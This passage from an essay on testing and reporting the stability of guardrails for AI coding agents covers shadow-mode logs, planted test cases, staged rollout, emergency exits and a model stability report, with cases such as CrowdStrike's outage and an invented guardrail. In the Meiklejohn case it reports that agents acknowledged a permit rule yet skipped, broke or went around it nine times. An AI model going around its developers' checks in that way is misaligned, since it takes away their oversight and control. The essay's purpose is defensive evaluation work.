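If the guardrail still blocks the deletion in the second step, the cause may be another rule, which is harmless, or the guardrail may be timing out and blocking everything. This test would have exposed the unreadable output that caused most of the small model's blocks in Jing and colleagues' study. If two rules cover the same case, the developer has to turn off both or find a case that only one of them covers.

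The cases should come from real records. In another part of Wu's system, an alert meant to fire when the language model became completely unavailable searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. Its test passed because the test supplied the phrase. Even with real cases, the method shows only that a rule is needed for the case tested. Wu's rules passed it six times out of six but caught none of the four new patterns.

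### Whether silence should count as a pass

If days are independent, 26 days without an alert rule out a daily alert rate above about 11% at 95% confidence, so the observer could still raise an alert about every nine days. For the 12 enforcing days alone, the bound is about 22%. This is modest evidence that the observer won't raise frequent false alarms. It doesn't show that the observer catches what it should, and the same bound limits how often it could have been useful.

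Wu gives reasonable arguments for accepting a silent window anyway: switching on a quiet detector adds no noise, the decision can be reversed by changing one setting, and waiting indefinitely for a true alert is itself a bias. The wait could be long. If a catchable incident happened once a month on average, a 26-day window would contain none about 42% of the time, however good the observer was.

An observer with all its rules deleted would also have met Wu's three criteria. It would show no pattern of false alarms, go a window without alerts and make no calls to the language model. The offline tests distinguish Wu's observer from one without rules, but they weren't among the criteria.

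Later events also show that a period without alerts can include missed errors. By October 5, enforcing mode had run for 56 more recorded days without an alert. On August 18, Wu read a nightly summary and noticed that it contained an invented credibility label and gave a social-media source a higher standing than it deserved. The observer had flagged neither error. The same day, Wu added a sixth rule that catches both.

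A silent window should therefore count as a pass on false alarms, up to its bound, and only if planted cases show that the detector was working at the time. That was probably enough for Wu, since a mistaken alert costs a person a few minutes. A guardrail that can stop someone's work needs more, and its shadow log can provide more, because reviewers can label the actions it allowed. A team might write down these criteria before it opens the log:

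| Question | The guardrail passes if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Does it block too much? | Reviewers find at most 2 false blocks in 1,260 independent harmless actions, for a limit of 0.5% | Fix the cause and test on new observations |
| Does it miss too much? | It stops all 30 staged harmful actions, none of which the developers used to write rules | Fix the cause and stage new cases |
| Are its rules working? | It catches every planted case, and misses the case when the rule is off | Repair the rule or remove it |
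| Does the switch work? | The planted command runs in observing mode and stops in enforcing mode | Repair the switch before reading further |
| Is there enough evidence by the end date? | The log holds the numbers above for every named host | Extend once by four weeks, then drop the host from the claim |

The last row matters because a team that can extend the window at will can wait for a lucky stretch. The team should also list in advance which records it will exclude, such as those from its own tests. If a criterion turns out to be badly written, the team can change it, but the change needs a date and a reason and should apply only to data that nobody has read. Wu likewise adds amendments to the protocol and leaves the original wording in place.

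### Waiting too long and starting too soon

Wu had seen both mistakes in the same system. One check that everyone considered verified turned out to do nothing, and useful defences stayed in shadow mode because their operators were cautious.

Suppose agents propose 50,000 actions a month, 10 of them harmful, and the guardrail would stop 6 of the 10. Each extra month of observation without enforcement lets those 6 go ahead. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, enforcing now would cause about 1,000 false blocks a month, or roughly 167 for each harmful action it stops. If another month's work would cut the false-block rate to 0.4%, enforcement would then cause about 200 false blocks a month, or roughly 33 for each harmful action stopped.

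Whether 167 interruptions are too many depends on how much harm the 6 actions would do. A team might accept that many if each action would destroy a database, but find them a nuisance if the actions would only leave stray files behind. People who get too many false blocks may also turn the guardrail off, which would end its protection in later months too. Doing the calculation separately for each rule lets a team enforce the rules that are ready and keep observing the rest.

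An end date guards against permanent observation. On that date, the team has to enforce the guardrail, narrow its claim or withdraw it.

### A permit check that stood in the way

In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a case of enforcement going wrong. Agents write much of the code for his app Zabriskie, where music fans chat during live shows. To slow the agents down, he required every proposed code change to include a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to proof that it had passed its tests. An automated check rejected changes without a valid permit.

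One evening in April 2026, during a concert, every page of the app went blank. An agent had added a heart animation that crashed each page once it finished loading. The agent had a valid permit, and its tests had passed because they checked only the loading screen. Meiklejohn needed to restore an older version, but the usual route required passing the permit check and the other automated tests, and he didn't have the ten minutes that would take. He bypassed them and rolled back three releases directly at his hosting provider.

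The check had also blocked every code submission while he was strengthening it. Each attempt to submit code regenerated the proof file, which counted as an unsaved change. A new rule rejected all submissions with unsaved changes, including any that would have fixed the rule.

This is one developer's story about his own project, but each failure suggests a test. The blank pages were a false allowance, and a release criterion such as "every change has a valid permit" would have missed it. Meiklejohn has since added a test that fails if the page reports an error. The other two failures concern the emergency exit, which is the way a person gets past the guardrail when it is in the way. Before enforcing, a developer should try the following with the guardrail fully on:

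- Submit a correction to the guardrail itself, to see whether it blocks its own repair.
- Turn enforcement off while the guardrail's server is unreachable, and time how long it takes.
- Restore the previous version and run the planted cases again, to confirm that the old protection is back.
- Have the agent try to use the exit. It should fail.
- Check that using the exit leaves a record and that somebody has to turn enforcement back on.

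AWS recommends testing rollback every quarter, because teams that don't may discover during an incident that it is broken. It also warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies. Meiklejohn bypassed such a process in an emergency, and could do so only because his hosting provider had a separate control.

Turning a guardrail off can also cause damage. In December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was gradually rolling out a change to its web firewall. According to Cloudflare, an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that doesn't make changes gradually. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* attributes the outage that followed to this second step. For about 25 minutes, the network failed to serve 28% of the applications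 behind it (Cloudflare, 2025). The company later revised its emergency procedures, according to its *Code Orange Fail Small complete*. A developer should therefore test the off switch on a small group as well.

### Who may opt in

Observation should be opt-in, because the log exposes the people whose work it records. Meiklejohn's project shows why enforcement should not be opt-in. He first wrote the permit rule into the instructions his agents read, but an agent acknowledged the rule and still submitted code without a permit. He then wrote a hook to stop such submissions early, but someone had to install it separately on each copy of the project. The agents had no reason to install it, since it didn't help with their tasks. In three weeks, they skipped, broke or went around the permit nine times.

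A project's owner can reasonably choose whether to have a guardrail, but the agent shouldn't have that choice, so every action has to pass through the hook. An optional hook also makes the log incomplete. If half the copies of a project lack the hook, a developer who counts no harmful actions in the log has learned nothing about those copies.

### Gradual enforcement and the CrowdStrike update

Evidence gathered before release can miss a fault that enforcement exposes immediately, so starting with a few users is safer. The best-known example is CrowdStrike's Falcon, a conventional security program that runs on customers' computers and frequently receives files of detection rules. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed Windows machines around the world.

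CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of rule introduced that February, which could use 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. The 12 automated test cases and the first rules sent to customers all accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. A separate checking tool had approved the rule because it was also designed for 21 pieces.

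CrowdStrike sent out four rules of this type in March and April, and they all worked. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) names those successes, the March tests and trust in the checking tool as the basis for sending out the July rules. But none of the four earlier rules had used the part that was broken. A guardrail's clean log can be misleading in the same way if one of its rules was never triggered during the observed work, which is another reason to plant a case for each rule.

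The faulty file was available for 78 minutes. That was long enough to crash more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but the rule files skipped those stages. If the company had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected devices and waited for reports, about 80,000 would have crashed. Even after CrowdStrike withdrew the file, it took until July 29 to bring about 99% of the Windows installations back online. A rollback test should therefore cover recovering from the damage as well as removing the cause.

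CrowdStrike now sends each rule file to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, waiting after each step. It rolls the file back if it sees crashes, slow machines or a jump in false alarms, and customers have more control over when they receive the files. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires the company's security partners to release updates gradually and monitor them. The lesson applies directly to guardrails whose developers treat new rules as mere settings. Uber also distributes *Persona Guardrail*'s rules as settings, but it puts each new set through offline tests, human review, shadow mode and a limited release that enforces the rules, without changing the set along the way. If something gets worse, Uber keeps the previous set in force or restores it.

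A crash is obvious, whereas false blocks have to accumulate before anyone can tell that the rate is too high. Each stage therefore needs a minimum number of actions as well as a waiting period. A plan might look like this:

| Enforced for | Before the next stage |
|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,000 harmless actions; every planted case stopped |
| 5% of users | 1,000 harmless actions on each host |
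| 25% of users | The same, including overnight jobs |
| Everyone | Continued monitoring |

Suppose a team predicts from the shadow log that the guardrail will wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions, or 4 in a stage of 1,000, and plans to stop if it sees 10 or more false blocks. If the prediction is right and errors are independent, the team would stop by mistake less than 1% of the time. It would stop about 76% of the time if the real rate were three times as high, but only about 28% of the time if the rate were twice as high. A team that wants to detect a doubling reliably therefore needs larger stages.

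Reviewers need time to decide which blocks are false, so the software can pause the rollout as soon as the total number of blocks jumps, and people can then work out why. AWS recommends automatic rollback when quality falls below a set threshold. Some failures should stop the rollout after a single case, such as a guardrail that blocks its own repair or an approval request that nobody receives.

A false allowance usually isn't a reason to return to observing mode, because observing mode would have allowed the action too. One exception is when the guardrail replaced a protection that would have caught the action, and the team should then restore that protection. The other is when the agent took the harmful action to get around a block, because enforcement then contributed to the harm.

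A limit on a running total can block people as soon as it is switched on. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* can cap usage over a period, and a cap switched on partway through counts everything since the period began. Administrators can avoid surprise blocks by first running the draft rule against current usage. A daily limit on how many files an agent may delete could cause the same problem if someone turns it on in the afternoon.

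## What a stability report should state

Someone deciding whether to install a guardrail can't inspect the developer's log and usually has only the project's front page to judge it by. A stability report gives them a one- or two-page summary of the evidence for calling the guardrail stable. Medical reporting guidelines already list much of what the report should include, but a guardrail's developer has to add a few items.

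### Contents, item by item

1. Version and policy: the release number, a copy or hash of the rules, and the version of any language model the guardrail calls.
2. Hosts: the version of each, and the permission settings in force during the tests.
3. Workflows: the kinds of work the log covers and the kinds it doesn't.
4. Participants: how the developer found them, and how many people declined, joined and withdrew.
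5. Observation period: the dates, and whether the developer fixed them in advance.
6. Counts: for each host, the numbers of users, sessions, actions and decisions of each kind, and how many decisions reviewers checked.
7. Review: who labelled the actions, what they could see and how often they disagreed.
8. False actions: false blocks, false allowances and needless requests, with their causes.
9. Changes: anything the developer altered during observation, with the date and the effect on the counts.
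10. Approval tests: the result of each test on each host.
11. Known failures, including those the developer hasn't fixed.
12. Rollback: how to turn the guardrail off or restore the previous version, and when somebody last tried.
13. Withdrawal: the events that would end the claim.

The documentation of xaidr, an open-source guardrail, reports its counts well. Of the 186 shell attacks its developers intend it to catch, it catches 167 (89.8%) without any configuration. The developers count blocks and flags as catches, and tell readers who act only on blocks to use 165 instead. The total of 186 leaves out any attacks the developers don't aim to catch, so the catch rate is still biased in the guardrail's favor.

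Wei Wu's *Mechanizing the User's Eye* is a good model for reporting known failures. It lists ten silent failures that the observer itself produced during development. In one, the observer shortened a long text before passing it to its language model, and the model reported that the text had been cut off. A user who has read the list would know to suspect the observer first when it reports a similar problem.

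A stability report should state when the developer will withdraw the claim that the guardrail is stable, because that claim can become false without any change to the guardrail. For example, an update to Cursor broke approval requests. A developer who had promised to repeat the approval tests on each new version of Cursor, and to withdraw the claim if one failed, would have found the fault and would have had to tell users.

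### What transfers from medicine

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report. Such a study compares the test's results with a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition. A reviewed shadow log has the same structure, with the guardrail's decision as the test result and the reviewers' verdict as the reference standard.

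DECIDE-AI covers a later stage. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) list 27 items to report for small studies in which an AI system's advice affects the care of real patients. They distinguish this "live" evaluation from "shadow mode" in their glossary, so for a guardrail, DECIDE-AI corresponds to approval tests and the first stages of enforcement.

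| Medical item | Equivalent in a stability report |
|---|---|
| STARD: whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | Whether the log holds every action, a random sample or whatever volunteers chose to share |
| STARD: whether assessors knew the test's result | Whether reviewers saw the guardrail's decision |
| STARD: how researchers handled indeterminate results and missing data | What happened to inconclusive verdicts, timeouts and lost records |
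| STARD: a diagram of how participants moved through the study | How many actions reached the hook, the log and the reviewers |
| STARD: a table of test results against the reference standard | A table of decisions against verdicts |
| DECIDE-AI: changes to the system, with timing, reasons and effects | The same, for the guardrail, its rules and the hosts |
| DECIDE-AI: errors, with their rate, apparent cause and whether anyone could correct them | The same, for false actions and failed approval requests |
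| DECIDE-AI: how often users departed from the system's advice, and why | How often people refused requests or overrode blocks |

Bossuyt and colleagues also point out that a medical test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients and the setting. Similarly, a guardrail's false-block rate depends on the workflow.

Some reporting items need adapting for guardrails. Diagnostic researchers can often give every patient the reference standard, but nobody will review every action a guardrail allowed, so a stability report has to describe the random sample and how the developer used it to estimate results for all allowed actions. STARD calls for the time between the test and the reference standard because an illness can change in between. A logged action doesn't change, though the evidence needed to judge it may disappear. DECIDE-AI covers how users' performance changes with experience,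 which matters for a guardrail that requests human approval but hardly at all for one that only blocks actions.

Neither checklist has items for rollback or for withdrawing a claim. They were designed for study reports, but a stability claim is about software that people will keep using as its hosts change.

There is some precedent for using DECIDE-AI outside its original field. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of AI tools that write up medical consultations, uses DECIDE-AI items because those tools are also used live, change during deployment, fit into people's work and need safety monitoring. Guardrails share all these features. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents 18 new or modified items for AI-based tests, including some on datasets. A developer whose guardrail calls a language model should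 likewise state where the test cases came from and whether anyone tuned the guardrail on them.

Checklists have improved medical reporting only modestly. Evaluations of the original STARD checklist found that studies reported an average of 1.4 more items after its release in 2003. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 ultrasound studies, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 35 of 131 studies of AI products for eye images (27%) reported a fact as simple as the model's version. Sites that distribute guardrails could get more complete reports by withholding the "stable" label until the developer has filled in every item.

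A complete report can still describe a bad study, and Vasey and colleagues warn against treating adherence to their checklist as a sign of quality. They sensibly answer the complaint that the list is too long by pointing out that a researcher who didn't evaluate something can satisfy the item by saying so and explaining why.

### SIRF and withheld figures

Some developers have the evidence but won't publish all of it. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the Chinese company Xiaohongshu uses to find risky accounts on a content platform. The model judges accounts rather than an agent's actions, but as with a guardrail, a false positive penalizes someone who did nothing wrong.

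The offline results are fairly complete. The main test used 1,000 accounts, 596 of them risky. With the threshold set so that at least 95% of the accounts it flagged were risky, SIRF found 71.3% of the risky accounts. A comparison model without the extra training on the company's policies found 56.2%. The paper gives a confidence interval for the difference (11.7 to 18.5 percentage points) and states that choosing the thresholds on the same 1,000 accounts makes the results optimistic.

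The section on production use is much less detailed. The team reports relative changes, orders of magnitude and how it randomized an experiment, but withholds absolute volumes, exact thresholds, business impact, results by channel and confidence intervals, citing compliance. It promises the running time in months but gives only "multiple months". The team says this section corroborates that the system works but doesn't measure the size of an effect. That caveat is fair, but the abstract omits it and reports a reduction of about 70% in wrongful penalties.

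A reader can't tell whether wrongful freezes fell from 10% of frozen accounts to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%. The paper does say the change released accounts on the scale of a million users, which allows a rough estimate. If that was one million, all wrongly frozen, and they made up the whole 70% reduction, there would have been about 1.4 million wrongful freezes without SIRF and about 430,000 with it.

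Relative figures can also be ambiguous. The abstract reports "20% more mis-penalized samples recovered", while the production section describes releases equal to 20% of an older model's false positives. Suppose the older model had wrongly flagged 1,000 accounts and the company was already releasing 100 of them. SIRF would release 20 more under the abstract's wording, and 200 under the production section's. Absolute counts would show which is right.

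SIRF automatically escalates an account if its score is above the 99th percentile of scores for accounts labelled risky. That would normally cover about 1% of those accounts, yet the paper reports that SIRF escalated about 10% of all accounts the older model flagged. The percentile may come from a different set of accounts, but the paper doesn't explain the apparent inconsistency.

A stability report should include the error counts from a review, even if the developer has good reasons to withhold other figures. Total volumes can reveal how many customers a company has, and exact thresholds can help people stay just below them. But a developer can draw a random sample of 2,000 actions and publish the number of errors and a confidence interval without revealing whether the sample came from 50,000 actions or 50 million. An attacker also learns little from knowing that a guardrail wrongly blocks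 3 harmless actions in 2,000.

False allowances are harder to report, because a published example may show an attacker what works. The developer can tell users what to watch for by describing the kind of action and its effect, such as "scripts that delete source files", and keep the exact command private until there is a fix. Readers should treat a missing figure as unknown rather than bad, but it can't support the claim that the guardrail is ready for stable release.

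### A specimen report

Latch is an invented guardrail, and CodeDesk and ChatRelay are invented hosts. Latch's developer had set a limit of 0.5% on false blocks.

| Item | Latch stability report, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Stable on CodeDesk 4.2; beta on ChatRelay 2.7 |
| Version and policy | Latch 1.0.0, rules file 14, no language model |
| Workflows | Bug fixes and branch clean-up on macOS and Linux; no evidence on Windows or database work |
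| Participants | Newsletter invitation to 60 people; 22 joined, 2 withdrew; 12 of the rest used CodeDesk, 8 ChatRelay |
| Period | March 2–29, fixed in advance; no enforcement |
| CodeDesk | 9,000 actions in 300 sessions: 8,946 allowances, 36 blocks, 18 approval requests |
| ChatRelay | 6,000 actions in 200 sessions: 5,973 allowances, 18 blocks, 9 approval requests |
| Review | Two reviewers, blind to decisions, labelled all 81 blocks and requests and 1,000 random allowances. They disagreed on 12 (kappa 0.89); 2 unsettled cases count as false blocks |
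| False blocks | CodeDesk 12 (0.13%; 95% interval up to 0.29%); ChatRelay 6 (0.10%; up to 0.29%). Causes: build-folder deletions 11, timeouts 7 |
| Needless requests | CodeDesk 6, ChatRelay 3, all for pushes to the user's own branch |
| False allowances | CodeDesk 1 in 600 sampled (a script deleted source files); ChatRelay 0 in 400 |
| Changes | None |
| Approval tests | CodeDesk 10 of 10; ChatRelay 9 of 10 |
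| Known failure | With no screen available, ChatRelay drops the request and the task hangs; the action doesn't run |
| Rollback | `latch off` works offline; restoring 0.9.6 took two minutes per host |
| Withdrawal | Any failed approval test on a new CodeDesk version, or false blocks above 0.5% |

The error rates are about equally good on both hosts, so the approval tests alone explain the different labels. "Beta" is reasonable for ChatRelay because the failure wastes time but doesn't let an unapproved action through, and someone who never runs unattended tasks may not encounter it. If the action had run without approval, a beta label would not have been enough. The developer would have had to make Latch block whenever no screen was available or stop supporting the host.

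The version number can't show this difference, because 1.0.0 applies to the release on every host. The developer therefore has to state each host's status wherever people install Latch, or ChatRelay's users will reasonably take "1.0.0" to mean that Latch is stable there.

### Wording the claim

| Overstatement | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| "No false positives" | "No alerts in the period, so precision is undefined" |
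| "Works with CodeDesk and ChatRelay" | "Passed all ten approval tests on CodeDesk 4.2; on ChatRelay 2.7, approval fails when no screen is available" |
| "99.6% accurate" | "On CodeDesk, 12 false blocks and 6 needless requests in 9,000 actions; 1 of 600 sampled allowances was wrong" |

Wei Wu used the accurate wording in the first row to report the observer's quiet period. "No false positives" would have been literally true, but readers would have assumed that the observer had raised some alerts and that all of them were correct.

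The 99.6% accuracy figure is calculated correctly. One false allowance in a sample of 600 implies about 15 among CodeDesk's 8,946 allowances, so Latch made about 33 mistakes in 9,000 decisions. But only about 51 of the 9,000 actions were harmful or unauthorized, so a guardrail that allowed everything would have been 99.4% accurate. The share of those 51 that Latch blocked or asked about is more useful: 36, or 71%. This percentage still depends on a single false allowance in the sample, so the accurate version gives the counts and leaves out the percentage.

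A report that compares users of a feature with non-users should also state whether it controlled for who chose to use it. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. This doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference, since engineers who already produced more may have been quicker to adopt it. If Anthropic didn't control for this, an accurate statement would be "Users of auto mode shipped about 25% more code changes, but we didn't control for who chose to use it."

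### How much to ask of whom

A volunteer with ten users can't produce Latch's report. Even if none of the ten had a false block in a month, about a quarter of future users might still have one. The volunteer probably also has no second reviewer, and may not want to be responsible for holding other people's logs.

Much of the list doesn't depend on the number of users, though. One person can run the ten approval tests on a spare machine, record the versions, try the off switch and list the known failures. The report might read: "Version 0.8.2. Ten people used this on CodeDesk 4.2 in March. Three reported false blocks, all for build folders. Approval requests passed all ten tests. I haven't reviewed any allowed actions, so I don't know what it misses." This report supports a "beta" label and is more useful than a "stable" label with no explanation.

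A single developer can sometimes do much more. Wei Wu, working alone with an AI assistant, released the labelled incidents, the detector and its test results, so other people can repeat the tests. Expecting this of every volunteer would be unreasonable.

A large company has the traffic and staff to report all thirteen items for each product. Anthropic reported some of them in its August announcement. It named the tested versions of Claude Code and Codex, and noted that OpenAI had since released an update that could change Codex's result. It also warned readers not to take auto mode's 7% miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks as the rate on real traffic. But it left out the session counts behind its comparison of manual approval and auto mode, although it must have had them.

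Large companies should also pay for outside review of ordinary errors. Anthropic commissioned outside tests of attacks, but its false-block rate comes from its own evaluation. Medicine has the same weakness, since only 50 of the 131 studies (38%) in the review of AI products for eye images were independent of the manufacturer.

Business customers may need the evidence for their own approval processes. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in Britain's National Health Service that ran an AI system in shadow mode, then used the findings to configure it and prepare a safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough to use. A company that buys a guardrail could use a detailed stability report similarly, but a percentage alone would not be enough.

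The evidence required should depend on how widely a plugin is used and what it can do, as well as on the developer's size. If a volunteer's plugin ends up on thousands of machines or gains the power to approve changes to production databases, ten people's experience is too little to justify calling it stable. The companies that depend on it can supply reviewers and logs more easily than the volunteer can.
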